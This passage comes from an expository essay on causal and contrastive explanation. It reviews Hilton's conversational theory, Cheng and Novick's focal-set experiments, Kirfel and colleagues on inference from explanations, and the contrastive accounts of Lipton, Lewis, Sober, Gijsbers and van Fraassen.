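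| What the person ought to have done | Fincham and Jaspars, on responsibility | Why did she not stay in the queue, as the law required? She thought the rule ended at nine. |
| The intended outcome | Schank and Abelson, on plans and goals | Why did her plan fail rather than succeed? A broken-down bus was blocking the lane. |

All five answers can be true at once, but someone who wanted one of them would be dissatisfied with the other four. A theory of how people judge responsibility therefore does not conflict with a theory of how they explain failed plans.

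Some of the theories did conflict, though, making different predictions from the same information. Jaspars and colleagues expected people to see John as the cause when nobody else laughs, while others expected this when he laughs at every comedian. Hilton traced the conflict to the difference between particular and general questions. Suppose Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone else helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone else, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. People asked why he helped her this time mostly point to something about the occasion. They would probably still say that Paul is a helpful person, because he helps nearly everybody. When Hilton asked participants what people were like, instead of why an event had happened, they relied on how widely someone behaved that way and paid little attention to whether others did too.

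Hilton's list shows how much a foil can change an answer, but it doesn't predict which foil a given person will have in mind. He suggests that people compare an event with the normal case unless the wording or the situation points to a different foil.

### Finding the cause and choosing what to say

Even a speaker who knows the foil may have several true answers to give. Hilton, Rainer Mathes and Tom Trabasso divided explaining into two stages. In the first, people look for the account of the event that is most likely to be true. In the second, which the three researchers called explanation tuning, people use that account to answer a particular question from a particular person.

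For the second stage, Hilton borrowed four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice, who had argued in 1975 that people in ordinary conversation cooperate and expect each other to follow them. Speakers should say what is true or probably true (the maxim of quality), and they should be informative (quantity), relevant (relation) and clear (manner).

Hilton's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart about 70 seconds after lift-off in January 1986. He followed the search for the cause through reports in the *New York Times*. On 1 February suspicion centred on the right-hand booster rocket, which had lost power, and the next day on one of that rocket's joints, where a flame had burned through. On 9 February earlier warnings that the joint's seals might fail became public. On 19 February it emerged that the right-hand booster had been colder than the left. The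 final account was that cold had stiffened the rubber rings in the joint, so they did not seal it.

At each step the explanation became more precise, and so more likely to be wrong. "Something about the booster rocket" was the safest explanation, but nobody could have used it to prevent another accident. If people wanted only the explanation most likely to be true, they would have stopped there. Hilton concludes that people give up some certainty to get more information, which in Grice's terms means trading quality for quantity.

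Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why the shuttle was lost, and hears that the launch took place in cold weather. The answer is true, but the listener won't see its relevance without knowing that the joints depended on rubber seals and that rubber stiffens in the cold. The listener could also accept the correct cause and still misunderstand the accident. Investigators at one point suspected that the blast at lift-off had thrown ice against the shuttle and pierced its skin, and "because it was cold" would have fitted that theory too. Someone who already knows about the cold will learn more from hearing about the seals, and someone who doesn't know the term "O-rings" needs to hear "rubber seals".

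The right answer depends on the question as well as the listener. The seals are a good answer to a question about the shuttle's design, and the cold is a good answer to one about the decision to launch. The cold also explains why Challenger was lost on this flight and not an earlier one, since the seals had the same design then. But a condition that is irrelevant to one question may still be the best thing to change. Engineers who accept the cold as the answer still have good reason to redesign the seals, because the accident would not have happened if the seals had not been weak.

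In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) tested whether speakers adapt to their listeners in this way. Participants explained an event with several necessary conditions, and they tended to name the one the enquirer didn't know about. In a second experiment, participants changed their explanations for enquirers who knew different things. Some earlier work had predicted that people skilled at adjusting their behaviour to an audience would do this more, but the researchers found no evidence of that.

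### When a true explanation stops being a good one

In Hilton's theory, an explanation can fail by being false or irrelevant. He used two stories by the decision researchers Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth to show that people treat these as separate faults.

In one story, a factory worker with lung cancer sues his employer. He points out that the cancer rate in his factory is nine times the rate in comparable industries. The company's lawyers reply that he smokes heavily and that lung cancer runs in his family. In the other, a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks. The reader then learns that this happened during a routine test in a watch factory.

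In both stories, the added information makes the obvious explanation less satisfactory. Working in the factory no longer seems a good explanation of the cancer, nor does the hammer blow seem a good explanation of the broken glass, for which a fault in the glass now seems better. Hilton asked participants what exactly had changed.

After hearing about the smoking and the family history, participants thought it less likely that the worker's job had caused his cancer and that the job had been necessary for it. They also rated the explanation as less true, less informative, less relevant and less good. After hearing about the test, participants were as sure as before that the watch broke because the hammer hit it, and they still thought the blow was necessary. They rated this explanation as no less true, but as less informative, less relevant and less good.

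The watch story matters most because it suggests that an explanation can lose its relevance while people go on believing it. But the evidence is thin. It comes from an unpublished manuscript, Hilton reports no averages, and failing to find a significant drop in belief does not prove that there was none. The result also doesn't settle the dispute over Willie Sutton, because the participants did not say that the hammer was no explanation at all.

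Hilton used the same distinction to explain an apparent mistake in logic. Other researchers had asked participants why John went into a restaurant. Participants thought "he was hungry and had money in his pocket" was more likely to be part of the explanation than "he had money in his pocket", although two things can never be more probable together than one of them alone. Hilton suggests that participants were judging relevance as well as probability. The money alone is a poor answer, because most people with money in their pockets are not on their way into a restaurant. It becomes relevant once the listener knows that John was hungry. Hilton and a colleague later found that people rated facts like the money as more relevant after learning the person's goal.

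### Cheng and Novick: causes make a difference within a chosen set

The experiments on speakers and listeners are limited as evidence about causes because they show only what people say, and people may leave out something they regard as the cause if the listener already knows it. In *Causes versus enabling conditions*, Cheng and Novick (1991) set out to measure what people regard as the cause separately from what they say. They also offered a theory that distinguishes causes from mere conditions without relying on normality or conversation.

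They argue that people have a limited set of cases in mind when they ask about a cause, which Cheng and Novick call the focal set. Within it, people compare how often the effect occurs with a factor and without it:

difference = (share of cases with the factor in which the effect occurs) − (share of cases without the factor in which the effect occurs)

If the difference is noticeably above zero, people regard the factor as a cause. Suppose the question is why a forest caught fire, and the focal set is the forest's last thousand days. Lightning struck on ten of those days, and fires broke out on four of the ten. Fires also broke out on two of the other 990 days. The difference for lightning is 4/10 − 2/990, or about 0.4, so lightning is a cause. Nobody can work out the difference for oxygen because there were no days without it. But oxygen makes a difference in other sets, such as one that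 includes rooms without air, so it is a mere condition. The stones on the forest floor make no difference to fires in any set, so they are irrelevant.

Cheng and Novick object to the idea that causes are abnormal for several reasons. Normality cannot separate mere conditions from irrelevant facts. If Jones was wearing his wedding ring as usual when his flat exploded, the ring was as normal as the oxygen in the air, but only the oxygen was a condition for the explosion. A virus is still the cause of a disease however common the virus becomes. Sunlight causes skin cancer, although sunlight is common and skin cancer is rare. And if people called something a cause only when its effect was undesirable, sunlight would cause dandelions to grow but would merely permit the daffodils beside them to grow.

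The objection about the ring is the weakest, because Hart and Honoré, and later Hilton and Slugoski, first test whether a factor is a necessary condition, and the ring fails that test. Cheng and Novick can claim only that their theory does in one step what the others do in two. The virus and sunlight examples are more serious objections, and they resemble Lipton's complaint that the abnormality rule excludes too many causes.

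Their first experiment tested the role of conversation. They asked 76 students to imagine Joan, who has a flourishing garden. A visitor asks her what makes her plants grow so well when some of the neighbours' plants are brown and shrivelled. For half the students the visitor was Joan's mother, and for the other half it was a friendly alien who knew very little about plants. The students first answered in their own words, then sorted a list of factors into causes, mere conditions and neither.

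| | Alien | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned watering | 66% | 32% |
| Mentioned sunlight | 26% | 5% |
| Called watering a cause | 90% | 90% |
| Called sunlight a cause | 18% | 21% |

The students told the alien more than they told the mother, as Hilton and Grice would expect. But the listener's knowledge had almost no effect on what the students called a cause. Every student knew that plants need sunlight, yet about 80% called it a condition rather than a cause, presumably because the neighbours' gardens had as much of it as Joan's. Most students who hadn't mentioned watering or fertilizer still called them causes. So the experiments by Slugoski and colleagues show how speakers choose what to mention, but they can't show what speakers believe the cause is.

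The second experiment, with 78 students, tested the role of normality. In one story, a farmer called Greg had five fields of corn with the same sun and water, but the corn ripened only where the soil was rich. In one version, four of the fields had rich soil, as did most of the valley. In the other, only one field had rich soil, in a valley where generations of farming had exhausted the land. In a second story, a boy's garden had the same soil and water everywhere, but dandelions grew only in the sunny parts. Sunny ground was common in one version and rare in the other.

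Most students called rich soil a cause of the corn's growth, whether it was common (91%) or rare (89%), and sunlight a cause of the dandelions' growth, whether it was common (95%) or rare (91%). But only 12% called sunlight a cause in the corn story, where every field had the same amount, and only 7% called soil nutrients a cause in the dandelion story. It also made no difference whether the plant was one that people want, like a farmer's corn, or one that few gardeners want, like dandelions. These figures leave out students who had a different comparison in mind (11% to 17%, depending on the version), but including them changes the pattern very little.

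This is strong evidence against the rule that only an abnormal condition can be a cause. It also suggests a better account of Hilton's broken watch. The hammer hits every watch in the factory test, so the blow cannot distinguish the watch that broke from those that survived. The blow is a mere condition because it is the same in every case, which is a stronger requirement than being normal. Rich soil, for example, was normal in Greg's valley but varied between fields.

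Which cases people compare may still depend on what they consider normal. Cheng and Novick say that the context implies the focal set, but they don't explain in general how it does so, and the questions in their experiments made the comparison clear. Joan's visitor mentions the neighbours' plants, and the question about Greg's corn mentions the recently cleared fields. Most everyday questions don't specify a comparison. When Ralph trips over Linda, people have to decide for themselves to compare him with an ordinary dancer, and they need to know how ordinary dancers behave. Hilton's theory addresses how people do this, but Cheng and Novick's does not.

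The pen study raises another difficulty for Cheng and Novick. Counting past mornings would give no reason to single out the professor, so their theory works only if people compare that morning with one on which everybody followed the rules. In that case, a rule has determined the focal set. Cheng and Novick had set aside questions of responsibility, so this is more a gap in their theory than a refutation of it.

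### What listeners infer from the cause that a speaker names

If speakers choose causes in a regular way, listeners can learn from the choice. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who has to pass tests in anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. Suzy comes home and says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Most people would guess from this that anatomy was her weak subject.

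The guess relies on how speakers choose which cause to name, which is more complicated than Hart and Honoré supposed. People usually name the more unusual of two events as the cause when the outcome needed both, but tend to name the more normal one when either would have been enough. Kirfel and colleagues tested whether listeners use this pattern.

Their participants watched animations in which two balls rolled towards a third. Each had to get past a barrier, and one barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In one version both balls had to hit the third ball to send it through a gate, and in another one hit was enough. Other participants saw two office workers setting off a motion detector on a day when their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants first chose an explanation themselves, then read one by someone called Ben and had to work out which of two scenes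 he had seen.

In the first experiment, 154 participants knew whether both events had been needed and judged whether Ben had named the unusual event or the normal one. On a scale from 0 (certainly the normal one) to 100 (certainly the unusual one), their average was 85 when both events had been needed and 41 when either was enough. In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which event was unusual and judged whether both had been needed. On a scale where 100 meant that both were certainly needed, their average was 74 when Ben named the unusual event and 27 when he named the normal one.

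Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how confident listeners should be. In the second experiment, 87% of participants had themselves named the unusual event when both events were needed, and 33% had named it when either was enough. If the two kinds of scene are equally likely beforehand, the probability that both events were needed, given that Ben named the unusual one, is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73, which is close to the participants' average of 74. For the case where Ben names the normal event, Kirfel and colleagues give a probability of 0.275, but they seem to have subtracted the earlier result from 1. The correct calculation is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, so these listeners were more cautious than Bayes' rule justifies.

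The task was easier than most conversations, because participants had only two scenes to choose between and had just explained similar scenes themselves. Even so, the results suggest that a speaker can mislead people by naming a true cause. If anatomy had been Suzy's best subject, her flatmate would have formed a false belief. Similarly, a loan applicant who reads that the bank refused her because of her debts may conclude that her debts are unusually large, when the letter's writer had only picked one of several necessary conditions.

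Kirfel and colleagues point out that the need to communicate does not explain why speakers have this habit, because listeners could infer just as much if everybody did the opposite. One possible reason is that speakers cite the event that would be most worth changing. Suppose both balls are needed to send the third through the gate. If the ball with a 20% chance gets past its barrier, the third ball has an 80% chance of going through the gate, and if it doesn't, the third ball has no chance. The difference is 0.8, compared with only 0.2 for the ball with an 80% chance. If one ball is enough, the two differences are swapped, so the ball that usually gets through makes the bigger difference.

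This is the same subtraction that Cheng and Novick use, so their theory can explain why people often prefer unusual causes. Their corn experiment could not have shown this because only one factor varied in each story, and the difference for that factor was 1 whether rich soil was common or rare. Rarity matters when several factors vary and the effect needs all of them.

People follow the habit less reliably when either event would have been enough. In that case, about a third of participants still named the unusual event. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that speakers also want to tell listeners something they would not have assumed, and an unusual event is always more surprising. When both events are needed, the surprising one also makes the bigger difference, but when either is enough, a speaker has to choose between the surprising event and the one that makes the bigger difference.

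## Fact and foil: what a contrastive question asks

In many of these experiments, people had to work out which alternative a question concerned. Philosophers who study contrastive questions usually state that alternative, the foil, and ask what a correct answer to "why P rather than Q?" must contain. They have tried their proposals on two small cases.

In one case, Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and most of them never get it. The other case comes from David Lewis's *Causal Explanation*, where he asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He answers that Monash University in Melbourne had invited him. He also likes places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains, but that doesn't answer the question, because it would have helped cause a visit to any of the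 other places too.

### Three models

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, compares three accounts of what such an answer must do.

In the exclusion model, the speaker explains P as if nobody had mentioned Q, and then points out that P ruled out Q.

On Lewis's model, the speaker cites a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened instead. Lewis's own wording is slightly broader, because it covers information about the causal history of P that would not also have applied to the history of Q.

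Lipton's own proposal is the difference condition, which the computer scientist Tim Miller later formalized for AI systems. The speaker must cite a cause of P and, in Lipton's 1990 wording, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q" (quoted in Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012, *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*). The history of not-Q is what really happened to Jones, whereas Lewis's model concerns what would have happened if Jones had fallen ill. Lipton took the idea from Mill's method of difference. If two cases share every possible cause but one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, then it is a cause.

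The table shows how the models handle the two cases when the details vary.

| Cause offered | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion model | Lewis's model | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
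| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent one too | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lewis's wish to be near friends, when he had friends in both places | No | Yes | No | No |

The exclusion model fails in the Smith and Jones case because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. It fails in the Monash case because anything that helps explain the trip to Melbourne counts equally against Oxford, Uppsala or staying at home, so the choice of foil makes no difference to the answer.

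Lewis's model gives the right answer about the friends but not about the second invitation. A letter from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes his test even if Oxford had also written. Smith's syphilis passes for the same reason, since it could not have given Jones paresis. A defender of Lewis might compare kinds of cause instead of individual causes. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have caused a visit to Oxford, so the invitation no longer explains his choice. But this reasoning also rules out the invitation when only Monash sent one, and in that case it is a good explanation.

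The case of two invitations also bears on the dispute over whether Willie Sutton gave the priest part of an answer or none. Monash's invitation was a cause of Lewis's trip, because he would not have gone without it. But someone who knows that both universities invited him learns nothing from Monash's invitation about why he chose Monash over the other. A person can therefore cite a real cause and still answer no part of a contrastive question, as Sutton did.

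For Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and a foil is one way for askers to indicate which information they want. He would not conclude that explanation has a special pragmatic side, because explanations can go wrong in the same ways as information about anything else, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network. In either case, what the speaker says may be false, too little, already known or not what the listener wanted to hear. Mill could accept all of that, but he and Lewis still need a rule for finding the part of the history that answers a given question, and Lewis's rule picks the wrong part when there are two invitations.

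### Why compatible foils are the hard test

A foil is incompatible with the fact if the two could not both have happened, and compatible if they could. Lewis could not be in Melbourne and Oxford at once, but Smith and Jones could both have had paresis.

When the fact and the foil are incompatible, explaining the fact also helps explain why the foil did not occur. Whatever brought Lewis to Melbourne also kept him out of Oxford, so a model that includes little about Oxford will often give the right answer by luck. But Smith and Jones could both have been ill, so nothing about Smith explains why Jones is healthy. The exclusion model therefore makes the contrast impossible to explain, and Lewis's model makes it far too easy, because hardly any of the causes of Smith's illness could have made Jones ill. A model needs to include facts about Jones to give the right answer.

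Still, "rather than" suggests that only one of the two things could have happened. Lipton thinks this is because Jones is a stand-in. The asker would like to compare Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without paresis, and those two are incompatible. Nobody can observe the healthy Smith, so the asker uses the nearest real person.

Naming Jones as the foil also makes the question more definite. To answer "Why did Smith get paresis rather than not?", we have to say what would have been different earlier if Smith had stayed well, and such backward questions rarely have a clear answer. For example, if a match had not lit, it is unclear whether somebody would still have struck it. With Jones as the foil, the listener holds fixed whatever Smith's past shares with Jones's and looks for what would have been different in the rest, just as comparing India with other countries in drought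 holds the drought fixed. The asker doesn't need to know what the two pasts share. An incompatible foil helps in a different way. It is hard to say what would have been different if a runner called Johnson had lost a race, but easier if Johnson had lost to Christie.

Lipton uses the same point against Hempel. Suppose a car is belching black smoke, and its owner has a complete deduction of the smoke from laws and circumstances. Many of those circumstances also cause the car to run normally, so removing one may just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault. A deduction also does not automatically answer every contrastive question. A typical derivation of the rise of mercury in a thermometer explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, because the derivation assumes that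 the glass held.

### What the difference condition leaves open

Lipton admits that his condition is too simple. He has no general rule for what counts as a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that cannot help to explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. People usually see at once which absence matters, without being able to say how. Whether a cause has a counterpart also depends on how the speaker describes it. If Jones once had influenza, Smith's syphilis has a counterpart when the speaker calls it an infection, but not when the speaker calls it syphilis. Van Fraassen would leave such matters to what he calls the relevance relation, which depends on the context of the question. Lipton also leaves open whether a mere absence is enough, or whether the missing event must be one that would have caused Q.

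Another difficulty arises when there is no second case to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell. Similarly, when a particle swerves in a field instead of flying straight on, there is no second particle to compare it with. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, thinks that such cases refute the difference condition as a general requirement. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails. If Sutton robbed a bank rather than a sweet shop because he believed that the bank had more money, that belief also explains why he did not rob the shop.

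Sober proposes a condition that covers one history or two. A true statement X explains why P happened rather than Q if it adequately describes what caused P and what caused Q not to happen, and if

probability of P according to X > probability of Q according to X

Suppose one in ten people with untreated syphilis gets paresis. If only Smith has syphilis, his chance of paresis is 10% and Jones's is zero, so Smith's syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, got paresis. It does not explain why Smith got paresis rather than avoiding it, because he was nine times as likely to avoid it. If both men have syphilis, their chances are equal and syphilis explains neither contrast. Sober therefore agrees with Lipton about Smith and Jones, and he can also deal with the coin case.

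Lipton's list of open questions also includes how to handle several differences between fact and foil. Smith and Jones will differ in age, diet and occupation too, and some of these differences may have made Smith's illness less likely. According to Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, Lipton had suggested in 1990 that people narrow down the differences by preferring causes that tell them something new, and causes that were sufficient for the fact or necessary for it in the circumstances. Ylikoski adds that a full explanation needs a mechanism, an account of how the difference led to P rather than Q. He suspects that philosophers overlook this because they choose familiar examples in which everybody already knows the mechanism. His requirement rules out differences that had no effect, such as the two men's surnames. But several differences may still remain,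 and then even a question with an explicit foil has more than one correct answer.

### The problem of many absences

Lipton's wording requires something present in the case of the fact and missing in the case of the foil, but many explanations cite something missing from the case of the fact. For example, Daisy's houseplant died because she did not water it. Lavelle and colleagues therefore extend the condition to allow an event that is missing from the history of the fact and present in the history of the foil. They support this by swapping the fact and the foil. Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and, of two people on the beach, only one dives in to help. That person's confidence in the water explains why they dived in while the other stayed behind. If we ask why the other stayed behind, the answer is that they lacked that confidence. Since any contrastive question can be reversed like this,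 Lavelle and colleagues reckon that potentially half of all causal explanations cite absences.

But if absences count as causes, there are too many causes. Suppose Clover forgot to put the milk back in the fridge, and it went off. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, yet nobody would explain the sour milk by her failure to do it. Lewis accepted that such absences are causes. He held that the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive, and that statements like this are true but rarely worth making.

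Lavelle and colleagues think this is too generous, and that the foil determines which absences explain an event. If people nearby are dying of nerve gas and we are not, the absence of gas here may well explain why we are alive. Without such a comparison, "why are we alive rather than dead?" has no definite foil, because there are countless ways to die. For the houseplant, they take the foil to be the plant living on with Daisy looking after it unaided, so the Queen's failure to water it does not explain its death. They also suggest testing an absence by supposing that the missing thing had been present and asking whether the foil would have followed. If the plant already had a fatal fungus, watering would not have saved it, so the lack of water does not explain its death.

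This works only because the foil contains much more than the words "rather than staying alive", including the assumption that Daisy is the one who waters the plant. Hart and Honoré's rule for omissions relied on similar expectations. Lavelle and colleagues agree that people normally use such expectations, but say that an asker can choose a more unusual comparison.

Even then, the foil may leave room for disagreement. Suppose Clover always puts the milk away, but that morning the phone rang with news of a job interview and she forgot. Her omission and the phone call both explain why the milk went off, but the call might be the better explanation because it is where events first departed from a history in which the milk stayed fresh. Two people who ask why the milk went off rather than staying fresh could expect different answers because they imagine that history branching off at different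 points.

### One question or two?

Gijsbers (2011) argues in *Explanation and determination* that philosophers use "rather than" for two different things. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" concerns one event and its possible alternatives, which form a contrast class. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" combines two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. The alternatives are the same for both men, but the outcomes differ, and a single generalisation explains both outcomes. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels.

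In Gijsbers's view, every explanation has a contrast class, and only some also have a contrast of parallels. He tells the two apart by counting how often the answer uses the generalisation. To explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we have to apply "people with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis" once to Smith and again to Jones. But to explain why Jones rather than Smith won an essay prize, we need to apply "the best essay wins" only once, although the question names two people.

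If he is right, Smith and Jones are a less decisive test than Lipton supposed, because a model of contrast classes need not cover them. Two of the wrong verdicts in the table would then no longer count against the exclusion model and Lewis's model. Both models would still fail on Oxford's invitation, where the foil is incompatible with the fact.

Few people with syphilis develop paresis, which is a problem for Gijsbers's analysis. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, since Jones did not have syphilis and so could not have developed it. But on some theories, including Sober's, syphilis does not explain why Smith developed paresis rather than staying well. The combined question would then be easier to answer than one of its halves, which should be impossible if it is simply the two together. Gijsbers replies that syphilis does explain Smith's paresis. For readers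 who disagree, he suggests counting the combined question as answered when one half has a satisfactory answer and the other could still have one.

Ylikoski avoids the difficulty by asking a single question about Smith, namely why he has paresis rather than being like Jones, who does not. On this reading, every foil is incompatible with the fact. This is close to Lipton's idea of Jones as a stand-in, and it explains better than Gijsbers does why an asker can be satisfied with an answer that doesn't explain why Smith was unlucky compared with other syphilitics.

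### Is every explanation contrastive?

Van Fraassen, Garfinkel and others have claimed that every explanation has a foil, whether or not anybody states it. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) examines their argument, which starts from examples like this one. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "rather than throwing it away" or "rather than another fruit". That he was hungry can answer the first question but not the second. If two questions need different answers, answering them presumably means explaining different things. On this argument, nobody can explain the bare fact that Adam ate the apple without adding a foil.

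A few examples cannot prove a claim about all explanations, and an opponent can also deny that different answers must explain different things. Perhaps Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, and the priest wanted to know more. Or perhaps the answer to the plain question combines all the contrastive answers.

Lipton gives a counterexample to Dennis Temple and John Carroll's view that "why P rather than Q?" simply asks why P happened and why Q did not. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* one night rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. If explaining the contrast included explaining why he saw *Jumpers*, it could not be easier than explaining that fact alone.

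Carroll answers that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers objects with the case of someone who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. This preference still explains the choice between the two plays, but nobody would accept it as a reason for spending the evening at the theatre. Christopher Hitchcock has a more promising defence. He holds that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while taking for granted that one or the other happened. Given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough. This keeps the plain question as the basic one, but makes a contrastive explanation only part of the plain one.

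A more direct objection is that people can ask why something happened without having any foil in mind. Someone who sees a green flame and asks why it is there may mean neither "rather than a red flame" nor "rather than cool air". A defender of contrasts can always suggest "rather than there being no green flame here", but David-Hillel Ruben calls additions of this kind a "tedious pleonasm", and this foil does not narrow the question.

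### Chance events

Wesley Salmon, who developed a causal theory of explanation, used a chance event to argue that some explanations have no foil. Suppose that 20% of the balls in an urn are green and the rest are red, and somebody draws a green ball at random. In his view, the contents of the urn and the random draw explain why the ball is green, even though green was unlikely. But they do not explain why it is green rather than red, because they made red four times as likely.

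Sober accepts everything except the conclusion, because red is not the only possible foil. The urn held no purple balls, so its contents explain why the ball is green rather than purple. He answers the objection that nobody was thinking of purple by saying that what comes to mind is a matter of psychology and doesn't affect what explains what. This saves the claim that every explanation has some foil, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the ball was green rather than red. On Sober's own condition, there may be no explanation of that. If 1,000 draws produce 795 red balls and 205 green ones, the contents of the urn explain why the ball was red rather than green in the 795 red draws, but not why it was green rather than red in the other 205.

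Ylikoski rejects Salmon's starting point instead. If the contents of the urn explain a green ball today, they must equally explain a red one tomorrow, and he does not think the same facts can explain opposite outcomes. He is stricter than Sober. In his view, a coin's 65% chance of heads does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails, because tails remained possible. He thinks we can explain why the chance was 65% rather than some other figure, or why the coin landed on one of its sides rather than melting, and that there is nothing more to explain.

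Salmon thought this gave up too much, because single outcomes can matter in practice. Of 2,235 soldiers at an American nuclear test in 1957, eight later developed leukaemia. Chance alone could have produced that many cases, but it was unlikely to. Salmon thought the government had to consider this particular group when deciding on compensation. Ylikoski replies that the government was responsible for exposing the soldiers to a high risk. On that ground, a court can compensate those who fell ill without knowing why these eight developed leukaemia rather than eight others.

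### Gijsbers's reconciliation

Gijsbers thinks the two sides can agree. The theatre example shows that a contrastive explanation needs less than a plain one, so those who favour plain explanations should accept contrastive ones as parts of them. The green flame shows that someone can ask a plain question, but an asker who refuses every narrower foil is asking for everything that made a difference to the flame, which amounts to asking all the contrastive questions at once.

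Nobody can supply that much, and giving only the immediate causes can leave the question unanswered. In an example from Gijsbers, a man looks out of his third-floor office and sees a colleague falling past. Somebody tells him that the colleague was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, with nothing in the way to stop him. Together with the law of gravity, this is sufficient for what he saw, but he is as puzzled as before because he wanted to know why his colleague was outside the window rather than safely inside.

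Gijsbers argues that nobody can answer a contrastive question completely either, so defenders of contrasts can't win the argument by saying that people only ever give contrastive explanations. The reasons why the colleague is outside rather than inside go back through his life with no obvious end. Both sides must therefore accept either that a partial answer counts as an explanation or that nobody ever explains anything. Once they agree on that, Gijsbers concludes, they differ only over how to use the word "explanation".

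His account fits the house fire and the bank robbery well, but it fits chance events less easily. If a full explanation consists of the answers to all the contrastive questions, then a full explanation of the green ball would have to include why it was green rather than red. When the draw is truly random, no such answer exists. Salmon still holds that the urn's contents explain, though incompletely, why the ball was green, while Ylikoski denies that anyone can explain such an outcome. They disagree over whether the same facts can explain opposite outcomes, and they would still disagree even if both accepted that a partial answer can count as an explanation.

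## Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions and its critics

Two people who agree on the fact and the foil can still want different kinds of answer. If both ask why blood circulates rather than standing still, one may want to hear that the heart pumps it, and the other that circulation brings oxygen to the tissues. Van Fraassen (1980) accounts for both this difference and the foil in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, which comes from his book *The Scientific Image*. The book defends the view that science aims only at theories that fit everything observable, so a scientist can accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

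Many philosophers have objected that scientists also want theories that explain, which seems to require truths about what lies behind the observable facts. Van Fraassen replies that an explanation contains the same sort of information as a description and becomes an explanation by answering somebody's question. He compares this to being a daughter. Every daughter is a woman, but she is a daughter because of her relation to someone else.

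He also wanted to solve two puzzles that Hempel's model left open. One is that people sometimes reject a request for an explanation even though their theory covers the event. Physicists explain why uranium decays, but they decline to explain why a particular atom decayed at one moment rather than another, and they don't regard this as a gap in the theory. Kepler thought a theory of the heavens should explain why there are exactly six planets, but Newton declined to try.

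The other puzzle is that explanations seem to run in only one direction. A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. Given the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, anyone can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both deductions fit Hempel's model, but people accept only the first as an explanation.

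### The parts of a why-question

In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the proposition that the asker wants explained, which states the fact. The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation is the respect in which the asker wants a reason, and it determines which kinds of proposition can serve as answers. In symbols, with P for the topic, X for the contrast class and R for the relevance relation, the question is

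Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

The words "why P?" rarely settle X or R, so the listener has to work them out from the context.

One of van Fraassen's examples is an accident in a power station. A short circuit sends a current of a million amps through a conductor, and the conductor warps. An engineer who asks why may want to know about the events that led up to the warping, such as moisture in a switch. If she already knows those, she may want to know the standing conditions that allowed a short circuit to bend metal. Or she may want to know what function the bend serves in the station, if she thinks, perhaps mistakenly, that it has one.

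| Part | The engineer's question |
|---|---|
| Topic | The conductor warped. |
| Contrast class | The conductor warped; the conductor kept its shape. |
| Relevance relation | Being a standing condition that allowed the short circuit to warp it |
| Direct answer | The conductor warped, in contrast to keeping its shape, because it lay in the earth's magnetic field. |

In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that every other member of its contrast class is false, and that at least one true proposition bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class. He calls the first two together the central presupposition.

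Whether people should try to answer the question depends on their background knowledge, which he labels K and which includes the theories they accept and the facts they know. The question arises if K implies the central presupposition and does not imply that any of the presuppositions is false. Otherwise they should reject the question and correct the asker. If the conductor had warped a week before the short circuit, the engineer's colleagues would tell her so. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), gives the example of asking why Jimmy Hoffa was murdered. Salmon knew only that Hoffa had disappeared, so the question did not arise for him.

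The question about the uranium atom fails for a different reason. The atom did decay at that moment, but accepted physics implies that nothing made it decay then rather than later. A question can still arise when nobody knows the answer. Doctors don't know why one man with untreated syphilis gets paresis when most do not, but nothing they accept implies that there is no reason.

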